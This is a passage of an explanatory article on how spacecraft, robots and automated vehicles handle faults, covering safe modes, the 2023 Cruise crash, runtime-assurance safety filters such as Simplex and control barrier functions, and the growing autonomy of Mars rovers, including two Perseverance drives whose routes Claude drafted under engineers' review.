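The same outage at another time might have had a much smaller effect. Sinha and Beeson (2025), in *Initial Guess Generation for Low-Thrust Trajectory Design with Robustness to Missed-Thrust-Events*, simulated a 60-hour outage near the start of a 225-day journey to an orbit near the Moon. On the recalculated route, the spacecraft used 8 kilograms more propellant than the original 2,038 and arrived five days early. On shorter trips, a spacecraft may be unable to recover. Pilav (2026), in *One Neural Operator for Re-planning Low-Thrust Cislunar Transfers after Thrust Outages*, simulated outages on transfers of 15 to 19 days between two lunar orbits. When outages were about as frequent as those seen in flight, 17% of them made it impossible to arrive on time.

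Mission designers therefore build in spare time. Dawn's plan could absorb a 28-day shutdown at any point, Pilav notes. Psyche, a NASA probe on its way to a metal-rich asteroid, had to tolerate a shutdown of 10 days at any time and 22 days when the Sun was in the way of its radio signals. On 1 April 2025, NASA reported, the pressure in Psyche's xenon line dropped from 36 to about 26 pounds per square inch, and the craft switched off its thrusters as designed. Engineers traced the problem to a valve and switched to a backup fuel line, NASA announced. Psyche lost 76 days of thrusting, almost all of them to the investigation and repair that the automatic shutdown had left to people.

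### When stopping would lose the mission

A probe landing on Mars has no time to stop and wait for people. It falls through the atmosphere to the ground in about seven minutes, usually less time than a signal takes to reach Earth. If it switched off its equipment and turned to the Sun halfway down, it would crash while waiting for instructions. Nesnas and colleagues note that teams often disable or restrict fault protection during critical events, in case it does something unexpected that endangers the mission.

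A false alarm then becomes more dangerous than many real faults. In December 1998, the asteroid probe NEAR Shoemaker fired its main engine to match speeds with the asteroid Eros. The normal jolt of ignition exceeded a limit that engineers had set too low, and the software shut down the healthy engine within seconds. An error in the commands that followed compounded the problem, and controllers lost contact with the probe for 27 hours. It flew past Eros and entered orbit in February 2000, about 13 months late. Cancro cites the mission as an example of a rule-based design that looked simple but became quite complex once engineers had to coordinate the safing of every subsystem.

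Switching monitors off is also risky, since the craft may then fail to respond to a real fault. It makes sense when the standard response would be fatal anyway. Even an accurate monitor doesn't help if it can only make the craft wait and there is no safe state to wait in. Engineers can instead prepare responses that keep the manoeuvre going, such as having a second computer take over in mid-descent.

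For days at a time, NASA's Parker Solar Probe cannot safely wait for operators on Earth to correct a pointing error. It flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere, often out of contact, and its heat shield must stay between the Sun and the instruments, so the probe has to correct the error itself.

### Stopping on Earth

Factory robots are the closest equivalent to a coasting spacecraft. A typical one works behind a light curtain, a row of beams across the entrance to its work area. When a person breaks a beam, the robot makes a protective stop. The safety standard ISO 13855 calculates how far the curtain must be from the danger:

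S = K × T + C

Here K is the speed of the approaching person, T is the total time the system takes to stop, and C is an allowance for reaching through the beams. If someone walks at 1.6 metres a second towards a robot that needs half a second to stop, the curtain must be at least 0.8 metres from the robot, plus the allowance. The robot doesn't have to recognise the person or predict where they are going.

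Holding still can be the wrong response. If a robot arm has pinned someone against a table, stopping with the brakes on keeps them pinned. The robot safety standard ISO 10218 therefore requires a way to move the arm without its motors in an emergency.

A drone cannot stop for long, because hovering drains its battery. Many consumer drones that lose their radio link wait a few seconds, climb to a preset height, fly back to the take-off point and land. As with the pipeline robot, people have to choose the response in advance. A drone set to return at 30 metres, which is fine over a field, could hit a 40-metre crane. A drone inspecting the underside of a bridge may be safer hovering or descending, because climbing could take it into the deck.

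The software must also detect the lost link and carry out the plan. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its link over Maryland and did not turn back as it was programmed to. It flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control. The Navy blamed a software problem.

For automated road vehicles, the equivalent of safe mode is the minimal risk condition. SAE International's engineering standard J3016 defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may stop in its lane or leave traffic first. Stopping in the lane requires little more than working brakes, but other drivers may then hit the car, and it may block an ambulance. Pulling over avoids this, but the car must detect what is around it, possibly just after a fault or a crash has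 damaged its sensors or caused software errors.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, got this choice wrong in San Francisco. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's January 2024 report includes a technical reconstruction by the engineering consultancy Exponent. California's Department of Motor Vehicles also described the events in its order suspending Cruise's driverless permits.

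A woman was crossing the street against the signal when a car with a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car was going about 19 miles an hour. It braked too late to avoid hitting her and stopped with her underneath.

Its software had registered a collision and had to select a response. Cruise's cars stayed where they were after some kinds of crash, and after others they pulled out of traffic to reach a minimal risk condition. According to Exponent, the software was no longer tracking the woman's position accurately and classified the frontal impact as a side impact, so the car began to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet and reached 7.7 miles an hour before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

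Exponent found that one of the car's side cameras captured her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop, but the software did not correctly detect or track them. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

Cruise made its cars pull over after a collision to avoid blocking the street. In 2023 the San Francisco Fire Department recorded dozens of cases in which driverless cars, many of them stationary, got in the way of its crews, and a rule to stay put after every collision would have blocked more streets. But pulling over depended on the car correctly diagnosing its own crash when its picture of the surroundings was least reliable. A spacecraft's safe mode doesn't depend on the craft diagnosing its own fault. If the car had responded to an uncertain collision by staying still and calling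 for a person to look, it would have held up traffic, but it would not have dragged the woman.

Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay still after such a collision. The company estimated in its recall report that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Road testing alone would probably not have exposed such a rare fault. Staying still would not have helped if the car had stopped with its wheel already on her. Rescuers would have had to free her, as they would a worker pinned by a robot arm.

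### Recovering without a safe mode

Cancro predicted in 2010 that spacecraft would have to restore themselves to a working state after a fault, rather than just reach a safe one. In 2026 engineers were still working out how to give spacecraft the authority to do this. Ludwig, Tuohy and colleagues propose software called LASSO in *An Architecture for Trusted Long-Duration Satellite Autonomy*. It handles faults on board so that a satellite can avoid unnecessary safe modes. They note that a safe mode usually halts the satellite's observations and can lead to days or weeks of downtime.

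LASSO has three parts. A planner schedules the satellite's tasks, a detector looks for unusual readings, and an "executive" chooses a response. If one of the spinning wheels that turn the satellite develops too much friction, the executive could make the planner avoid photographs that need fast turns, and the satellite would carry on with the rest. The executive may only take actions that are reversible or have limited, well-understood consequences. People decide on other actions, such as a permanent switch to a backup wheel.

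Under this restriction, people can still undo a mistaken response, which is part of what made safe mode acceptable. But some mistakes can still do harm. A satellite that wrongly keeps working could run down its battery before anyone on the ground notices, whereas one that wrongly enters safe mode loses only time. The executive therefore needs a better diagnosis than a safe mode does.

Ludwig and colleagues have so far tested the planner and two candidate detectors in simulation. They used 50 normal orbits and three in which a wheel had about ten times the friction the manufacturer specifies for a new one. One detector consistently found the fault, and further tuning removed its few false alarms. The other missed the fault. The executive exists only as a design, so the tests have not yet covered the choice of response. Under the design, the satellite would still enter safe mode when its survival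 required it.

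## Safety monitors that limit what a robot may do

LASSO limits a program's authority by listing the actions it may take, whereas runtime assurance limits the outcomes. In runtime assurance, a capable but not fully verified controller runs the robot, and a simple, trusted monitor overrides it just before the robot would cross a safety limit. The override may last only seconds before the robot resumes its task, whereas a spacecraft in safe mode waits for human operators.

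*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a safety monitor, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

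Auto GCAS overrode a person, but the same arrangement suits a neural network, because the monitor checks only where the commands would take the aircraft. Aviation engineers normally verify software by tracing its code to written requirements. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) points out that they cannot do this with a component that learned its behaviour from data. With runtime assurance, they verify the monitor and the backup instead, and need not repeat that work whenever someone retrains the main controller. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers should still have some confidence in the main controller.

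### A complex controller with a simple backup

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that they cannot verify and a slow one that they can. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter any item, and then quickly check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the answer is always right whatever errors the fast program contains.

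A robot's monitor often cannot determine whether a command is correct. Sha's monitor therefore checks only whether the system would still be within a margin of stability after carrying it out. It rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest, even though some may be incorrect.

On a warehouse robot, the main controller might be a neural network that steers between shelves at speed, while the backup controller only brakes. The monitor reads the robot's speed and the gap ahead, and a switching rule determines when the backup takes over. The backup must take over while the robot is still in a recoverable state. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup, starting from it, can keep the system within its limits from then on. A rule that only required switching before the robot touched a shelf would be too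 weak. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time.

Suppose the robot is driving at 2 metres a second towards a shelf. Its brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow it by 2 metres per second every second. With v for speed, τ for the delay and b for the braking rate,

stopping distance = vτ + v²/(2b) = 2 × 0.5 + 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 + 1 = 2 metres

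The monitor must therefore act slightly before the gap shrinks to 2 metres, because the robot keeps moving between checks. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) gives the usual rule, which is to switch to the backup if the system could leave its safe region within the next update period. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot covers 0.2 metres between checks, so the backup must take over at 2.2 metres.

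Designers also need a rule for when to hand control back to the main controller. If it regained control as soon as the robot was safe, it might drive straight back to the limit, and the robot would jerk between driving and braking. Auto GCAS avoids this by continuing its recovery until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

According to Sha, the Boeing 777 follows the same principle. Its sophisticated normal flight controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that can be handled by a second controller, which uses simpler control laws from the older 747.

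These protections fail if the monitor stops running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. An operating-system fault that crashes the monitor or the backup therefore leaves the robot unprotected. One remedy that Sha describes is to put the trusted part on a separate chip.

### The mathematics of a gradual correction

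Switching to full braking is abrupt. A safety filter can instead adjust the command gradually as the robot approaches a limit. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, set out a widely used method. It relies on a control barrier function, h, which is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For the warehouse robot, h can be the distance left over after subtracting the stopping distance from the gap d:

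h = d − vτ − v²/(2b)

At 2 metres a second, h is the gap minus 2 metres. The filter accepts only commands that satisfy the barrier condition

dh/dt ≥ −αh

This means that h may fall no faster than a constant α times its current value. Far from the shelf, h may fall quickly, but the permitted rate shrinks as h does, and when h reaches zero it must not fall at all. If h starts positive, it therefore never becomes negative.

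To apply the condition, the filter needs to know how the requested acceleration a would change h. It calculates with the gap and speed the robot will have when the command takes effect, half a second later. Driving uses up v metres of the gap each second, and accelerating lengthens the braking distance by va/b metres each second. For this robot at 2 metres a second,

dh/dt = −v − va/b = −2 − a

If α is 1 per second, the condition becomes a ≤ h − 2. Suppose the neural network keeps outputting a command to hold the speed at 2 metres a second.

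| Gap | h | Permitted acceleration (m/s²) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 metres | 3 | 1 or less | The robot holds its speed |
| 4 metres | 2 | 0 or less | The robot holds its speed |
| 3 metres | 1 | −1 or less | The robot brakes at half strength |
| 2 metres | 0 | −2 or less | The robot brakes fully |

The filter always chooses the permitted command closest to the requested one. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, write this for a robot arm as

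minimise ½‖ã − a‖² over all ã that satisfy the barrier condition

where a is the requested command and ã the corrected one. An arm can move in several directions, so the smallest correction may be a detour instead of a stop. The calculation is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. In *VLSA* (2025), which tested a similar filter, it took about a third of a millisecond.

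Raising α delays the correction. With α at 4 per second, the warehouse robot could hold its speed until it was 2.5 metres from the shelf and would then have to brake much more suddenly. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) gives engineers a single setting of this kind to adjust how aggressively a filter intervenes.

Sometimes no command satisfies the condition. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that safety limits can conflict with the limits of the motors. Designers need to rule this out beforehand or provide a backup. The warehouse robot never needs more braking than it has, because h already allows for the stopping distance.

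### Tests on a fighter jet

An aircraft's motion is too complex for such a short formula. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, instead calculate h by simulating a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, from the jet's present state. The value of h depends on how close the simulated jet comes to any limit before it completes the turn. Their software, Guardrails, then blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

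command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0

The value of λ rises from almost 0 far from any limit, where the pilot has full control, to 1 at the limit, where the backup has full control. The constant β determines how close the jet must come to a limit before the backup has much influence.

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in 14 tests over five flights. The pilot tried to break the limits, which included an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a geofence (a virtual boundary around forbidden airspace). The jet never crossed any of them. In one test the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the geofence, but the software kept the jet parallel to it.

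Guardrails kept the g-force within its limits of 0.2 to 4 g less exactly. The jet exceeded them by fractions of a g because its real actuators behave less simply than those in the model. The jet also bobbed gently at the altitude limits as the balance of control shifted between the pilot and the backup, and the software began to intervene well before the jet reached the minimum altitude. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by giving the backup more control, but they wanted the pilot to keep some authority near the limits.

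The mathematical guarantee holds regardless of who or what gives the commands. This matters because AI agents have since flown the same aircraft on 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). However, an AI agent might put the jet into states that no test pilot tried, where the simplified model could be less accurate.

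### Robots that learned models control

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Huang and colleagues tested two of them, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on a real robot arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or push a drawer shut. An obstacle stood in the direct path. The arm made 20 attempts at each task under each condition.

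| | No filter | Filter | Filter and more varied training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts without a collision | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Tasks finished, π0.5 | 30–45% | 5% | 65–90% |
| Tasks finished, GR00T N1.5 | 35–70% | 40% | 70–90% |

The filter ended the collisions but left π0.5 almost useless, because the detours took the arm to positions that were missing from its training examples. Huang and colleagues then trained the models on the same number of examples, but with more varied routes to the goal, and most attempts succeeded. The retrained π0.5 still needed the filter, because without it the arm collided in 20% to 35% of attempts at the sponge task.

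The table covers 240 filtered attempts without a collision. That result is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as about one collision in 80 attempts. In commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" only if its rate is about one in a billion flight hours or lower. Tests of this size cannot demonstrate a rate anywhere near that low, so a claim of very high safety has to depend on the mathematical proof and on whether its assumptions hold.

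Those assumptions are harder to meet when obstacles move. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extended a filter to cover an arm's gripper, wrist and forearm. In simulation, this reduced the share of attempts with a collision from 66% to 27%. On a real arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

Agarwal's proof assumes that the hazard is stationary and that the robot knows its exact position. In the simulations, the software updated the position every quarter of a second, and a hazard moving at 5 centimetres a second travels 1.25 centimetres in that time. If no command satisfies the barrier condition, the software carries out the uncorrected command, so the robot has no equivalent of the Simplex backup. Agarwal therefore presents the drop in collisions as a test result, not a guarantee.

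### What a monitor can miss

Most of the errors that remain in such systems come from sensing. In *VLSA*, the filter raised the share of simulated attempts without a collision from 18.7% to 77.9%. The filter is proven to keep the gripper from hitting the obstacle, provided that the software's model of the obstacle fully encloses the real one. In most of the remaining collisions, the software had chosen the wrong object as the obstacle, misjudged its position or underestimated its size. Neural networks do much of this sensing, and they are about as hard to verify as the controller. The monitor as a whole is therefore no longer the simple, trusted component that Sha had in mind, even if the filter's equation is simple and proven.

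A wrong model of the robot itself has similar effects. If a wet floor halves the warehouse robot's braking, it needs 3 metres to stop instead of 2. A monitor that still acts at 2 metres would let the robot hit the shelf at about 1.4 metres a second.

Even with perfect sensing, a safety monitor can't prevent harms that its rules don't cover. For example, a robot required only to keep its distance from shelves could still drip acid along the aisle. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined a related problem by introducing random faults into an automated car's high-level commands. Monitoring the car's immediate safety was not enough to keep it on its mission, so a second check had to assess the commands themselves. Engineers can also use hazard analysis to look for missing limits systematically. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) describes one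 such analysis, which identified limits for a neural-network autopilot flying in formation.

Some harms, such as spilling the contents of a bag, are easy to name but hard to express as a formula. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a filter that learns to recognise this one. Without a filter, the robot arm lifted the bag and spilled it every time. A filter that switched abruptly kept the bag lowest but barely let the arm move it along the table, so a smoother correction is attractive. But if the barrier function h is itself learned, engineers again have to verify a neural network, this time inside the monitor.

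Designers can compensate for uncertainty with wider safety margins, but these cause needless stops. If they assume that the warehouse floor is always wet, the robot will brake 3 metres from every shelf and may be unable to use narrow aisles. A filter can also leave a robot stuck when there is no emergency. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses unwanted resting points, which can arise, for example, when the goal is directly behind a pillar and the filter cancels each attempt to move forward.

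The developers of Auto GCAS considered needless interventions so damaging that they ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot said a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off and lose its protection. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, the developers decided that an automatic recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

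Giving a robot more fallback controllers can also reduce needless interventions, since a robot that can swerve as well as brake can safely get closer to an obstacle. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs that combine several fallback controllers for this reason.

### From approving actions to setting boundaries

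With a reliable monitor, the supervisor can decide in advance where the robot may go, how fast it may move and how hard it may push, instead of approving each movement. For example, she might draw a geofence around the loading bay and limit an arm's push to 20 newtons, roughly the weight of a two-kilogram bag. If she wants the warehouse robot to be able to stop within 1 metre near the packing tables, the stopping-distance formula gives a speed limit of about 1.2 metres a second. Inside these limits, the robot acts at level 7 or higher on the ten-level scale.

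Hospitals already limit people's authority in this way. Sha describes pumps that let patients give themselves morphine after surgery by pressing a button. The system has to be safe whatever the patient does, so staff limit the dose rather than approve each press.

Setting boundaries for a robot requires more foresight than approving each action. An operator who sees a proposed cut through a fishing net may notice a diver behind it, even if she had never thought of that danger. If she only sets boundaries, she has to think of divers before the robot enters the water. A careless boundary also affects every action until someone corrects it, not just one action as a careless approval does.

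The right boundary can also change during a job. Auto GCAS gives pilots a normal setting and one with smaller margins for low flying. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery or switch the system off, and Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch helped pilots trust the system. A hurried warehouse operator with the same freedom might loosen a limit just because the robot keeps stopping. Her employer could let her tighten limits alone but require a second person to loosen them. Records of past interventions would help that person decide, and Auto GCAS stores data on every recovery it makes.

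## How Mars rovers and spacecraft took on more decisions

The people who plan drives for NASA's Perseverance rover choose its destinations and mark patches of sand that it must not enter. Elsewhere, the rover usually finds its own way around rocks. It also decides when to start many of its tasks. Most spacecraft decide much less for themselves. People on Earth work out what the craft should do and send it a command sequence, a list of timed actions to carry out.

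### Autonomy only where nothing else would work

Command sequences work well when people can predict what will happen to the craft. A probe in orbit follows well-understood physics, and Galileo at Jupiter and Cassini at Saturn could run on stored sequences for up to 14 days between contacts, according to Nesnas and colleagues. They say autonomy is necessary when something in the craft or its surroundings changes, people cannot predict the change, and the craft has to respond before its next contact with Earth. A rover that starts to slide on a steep slope meets all three conditions. A probe slowly approaching an asteroid may meet only the first, because the team can refine its estimates of the asteroid's shape and motion and still send new commands in time.

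Most early autonomy in space was for situations like the sliding rover. When Spirit and Opportunity landed on Mars in 2004, software estimated their sideways drift from pictures taken during the descent so the lander could correct it. In 2005, Japan's Hayabusa probe made the last 50 metres of its descent to an asteroid autonomously. Even in these cases, people usually checked the craft's condition first and handed over control only for a limited period. Mission planners tended to avoid autonomy where they could, and some reduced their scientific aims to do so. Nesnas and colleagues observe that a perceived increase in risk often outweighs higher productivity.

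Sceptics of autonomy point out that deep-space missions are rare and that Cassini succeeded with people on Earth making the decisions. Their case is strong for orbiters but weaker for machines that touch the ground, because people are much worse at predicting how soil will behave. *Roving on the Edge*, by Maimone, Verma and colleagues, describes a hill that Perseverance climbed in autumn 2024. The rover's planners expected an easy drive because the slope was moderate and the surface looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. But the soil gave the wheels very little grip, and drive after drive ended in a fault. The planners then noticed rocks poking out on the northern side and got the rover there by driving across the slope, at times backwards. The episode supports both sides, since the planners misjudged the hill from a distance but also found the way up.

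A robot may have to work alone because of limited communication time as well as distance. Intrepid, a proposed Moon rover, would be little more than a light-second from Earth, but it would have to drive 1,800 kilometres in four years and place instruments on the ground hundreds of times. A study of the mission found that there would not be enough communication time for people to direct all of this, so they would mostly set goals and deal with problems the rover could not solve.

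### The Remote Agent experiment

In May 1999, NASA tested giving software much broader authority by letting a program called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a probe on its way to an asteroid. Engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center and JPL had designed the program to accept goals instead of timed commands. A goal might be to run the ion engine for a certain period or to photograph asteroids for navigation.

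Remote Agent had three parts. The planner turned the goals into a schedule and resolved conflicts between them. For example, the probe could not point its camera at an asteroid while the engine had to push in another direction. The executive broke each scheduled activity into detailed commands and requested a new plan if an activity failed. The third part, Livingstone, diagnosed failures using a model of how the probe's valves, switches and other components should behave. When the readings did not match the model, it worked out which failure would best explain the difference. Unlike the monitors that trigger safe mode, it could then suggest a repair.

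During the test, Remote Agent could command the camera, the ion engine and the probe's orientation. The probe's ordinary fault protection stayed on, and controllers could end the test at any time. Controllers also simulated failures. In response, Remote Agent reactivated an electronics unit that seemed to have failed, ignored a sensor that gave false readings, and switched to a steering method that did not use a stuck thruster.

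The real failure occurred on the second day, when a bug in Remote Agent's own software kept it from turning off the ion engine on time. Two processes in the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other, so neither could continue. The error depended on such rare timing that it had not appeared in ground tests. Controllers stopped the experiment and found the cause the same day. They judged the error unlikely to recur, so they left the software unchanged and ran a shorter test three days later, in which Remote Agent achieved its remaining goals.

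The software planned a probe's activities and recovered from every simulated fault. But an error that extensive testing had missed stopped it within about a day, and people had to notice the problem. NASA did not put planning software in routine control of a rover until 2023.

Meanwhile, engineers gave similar authority to machines whose loss would matter less. The satellite Earth Observing-1 had already finished its main mission when its operators let it search its images for clouds and changes on the ground and choose later observations accordingly. A satellite in low orbit is also in frequent contact with the ground, so people can correct a bad choice fairly soon.

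### Who chooses a rover's path

Driving was an exception to this caution, because the signal delay rules out steering from Earth. In 1997, the first Mars rover, Sojourner, could detect rocks and steer around them. It measured the ground ahead at 20 points, while Perseverance measures 600,000 points at a time, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026).

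People on Earth choose Perseverance's waypoints, the points it must pass on its way to a destination. They also choose a driving mode, which determines how much the rover may decide between waypoints. Maimone and colleagues give the distance the rover had driven in each mode by 11 December 2025.

| Mode | What the rover does | Distance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full avoidance | Chooses a path around the obstacles it detects and the keep-out zones | 31,857 metres | 75.3% |
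| Guarded | Follows the planned path, but stops if it detects an obstacle | 257 metres | 0.6% |
| Keep-out zones only | Avoids only the zones that people have marked | none | 0% |
| Unguarded | Follows the planned path whatever its cameras detect | 9,911 metres | 23.4% |

Human planners set the keep-out zones. The rover's navigation system, AutoNav, is good at detecting large rocks and steep slopes, but according to NASA it does not detect hazards such as sand on its own. In full avoidance mode, people therefore choose the rover's destination and the areas it must avoid, and the rover picks the path.

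Maimone and colleagues also write that over 90% of all driving has been autonomous, but they do not reconcile this with the 75% in their table. The higher figure probably includes unguarded drives on which the rover maps the terrain as it goes but still follows the planners' path exactly. Such drives made up about 15% of its first 29.7 kilometres, and adding them to the full avoidance and guarded drives of that period gives 91%. Other accounts fit this explanation because they count the distance over which AutoNav evaluated the terrain. JPL puts it at more than 90% of the total, and Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*, put it at 88% of the first 17.7 kilometres. The 75% is the better measure of decision authority because it covers only the driving in which the rover could choose its own path.

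This freedom has not slowed the rover. It averaged 93 metres an hour in full avoidance mode and 82 in unguarded mode, although planners may use the two modes on different kinds of ground. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* reports that Perseverance crossed a boulder field about half a kilometre wide in around a third of the time other NASA rovers would have needed.

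On 19 June 2025 Perseverance drove 411.7 metres, more than any rover had driven in one day, and it chose its own path for 403 of them. People helped make this possible by arranging for the drive to start as soon as the motors were warm, and by allowing for the tilt of the ground so that the rover could drive as late as possible without the Sun shining into its cameras. On 11 October 2026 it passed Opportunity's record of 45.16 kilometres for total distance driven on another world. It had taken five and a half years, compared with almost 15 for Opportunity, which used an earlier version of AutoNav for only about 5% of its driving.

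AutoNav also works within limits that people set in advance. Its designers at first kept it off slopes steeper than 16 degrees, a limit based on a test rover's worst results in pure sand. The limit caused little trouble on the crater floor, but for two months in spring 2024 the ground was so steep or rocky that the rover could not use AutoNav at all. Engineers then relaxed some of the limits after checking the changes in simulations. During its climb out of the crater, Perseverance became the first Mars rover to attempt slopes steeper than 20 degrees with autonomous navigation.

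Planners sometimes loosen a limit for a single drive. In late 2024, the ground was so featureless that Perseverance could not measure its movement by comparing pictures, and the repeated failures halted two drives. For the next drive, the planners switched off the usual protection and required a successful measurement only once every 20 metres. The rover is designed to be able to free itself even after its wheels have turned for 20 metres without moving it forward, and the ground there was firm. After another 26 metres, the surface became more varied and the measurements worked again.

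### Finding its own position

A rover with permission to choose its path may still have to stop because its position is uncertain. Perseverance tracks its position from picture to picture, and on a long drive the small errors can add up to 35 metres, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026). Keep-out zones are fixed places on a map, so if the rover could be 35 metres from its estimated position, a zone that seems to be 30 metres away might be right in front of it. The rover therefore often stopped early and sent a panorama to Earth, where specialists matched it to orbital images. The rover could wait a day or more for the answer.

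On 2 February 2026, Perseverance did this matching itself for the first time in regular operations. Its software compares the panorama with an orbital map stored on board and finds the rover's position to within about 25 centimetres, which takes around two minutes. In tests on data from 264 earlier stops, it found the right position every time.

The rover's main computers are too slow for this, so the software runs on a commercial processor that Perseverance had used to communicate with Ingenuity, a small helicopter. Some of that processor's memory has become unreliable, so the software avoids the faulty parts and repeats the calculation. The rover accepts the position only if two results agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. On 2 February the first attempt failed and the next two matched. As in the Simplex architecture, a simple check monitors a less trusted component, but this one catches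 only random errors, because if the map were wrong, every run could produce the same wrong position.

JPL writes that the rover can now drive "potentially unlimited distances" without contacting Earth. People still have to send it a map of the area first, and glare forces it to park by mid-afternoon when it is driving towards the Sun.

### Choosing which rocks to study

When a rover arrives somewhere new, scientists normally need to see its pictures before they can choose a rock for it to examine, which can delay the work by a day. Software called AEGIS, which NASA has used on Opportunity, Curiosity and Perseverance, lets the rover choose a rock without waiting for the scientists. It finds rocks in a picture of the surroundings and ranks them by features the scientists have specified, such as size or brightness. It then points an instrument at the best match. On Curiosity and Perseverance,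 the instrument can be a laser that vaporises a tiny spot of rock to reveal what it contains.

In 2017 Raymond Francis and colleagues reported that AEGIS had hit the kind of rock Curiosity's scientists wanted in 93% of attempts, versus an estimated 24% for blind aiming. They did not compare AEGIS with a scientist choosing from the same picture, but blind aiming is the more relevant alternative when the rover would have to wait a day for the scientist's choice.

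A poor choice by AEGIS wastes only a few laser shots, and the scientists can pick another rock the next day. The scientists still choose the rocks that Perseverance drills, because it has a limited number of sample tubes. In spring 2025, with eight tubes left, they asked engineers for a way to empty a tube before sealing it, in case the rover later found a better rock.

### Two drives planned with an AI model

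People had always chosen the waypoints. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December along routes planned by Anthropic's Claude. The model worked on Earth, using images from a Mars orbiter and measurements of the ground's slope. JPL reports that the model identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples and produced a continuous path with waypoints.

According to Anthropic, JPL engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover, and Claude then put the route together from ten-metre segments, criticised its own work and revised it. Claude also wrote the commands in the specialised language that rover planners use.

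The engineers ran these commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's predicted positions. They also reviewed the route and made minor changes. For example, ground-level pictures, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly than the orbital pictures did, so the drivers divided the route more finely there. JPL's statement that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners" is therefore true only of the first draft.

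Once the rover was moving, AutoNav could still steer it around obstacles between the waypoints. Claude had roughly level 4 authority on the ten-level scale, since it suggested a route and people decided what to do with it. The rover had no more authority than on an ordinary drive.

The engineers estimate that planning with Claude will halve the time needed to prepare a route. Two drives are too few to test this, and the time saved will depend on how long people spend checking each plan. The method does not seem to have replaced the usual one. In October 2026, JPL still described AutoNav as plotting a course between waypoints that planners on Earth had selected.

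### Letting the rover manage its day

Perseverance gained control of its schedule on 5 October 2023, when its team began using software called the Onboard Planner. Before then, the rover carried out its activities at times that people on Earth had fixed in advance (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*).

Fixed times are wasteful because nobody can predict exactly how long an activity on Mars will take or how cold the rover will be. JPL (2025) notes that operators usually overestimated the time and energy an activity would need and then added a margin. Parjan and Gaines (2024) write in *In OBP We Trust* that every Mars rover mission had faced this difficulty.

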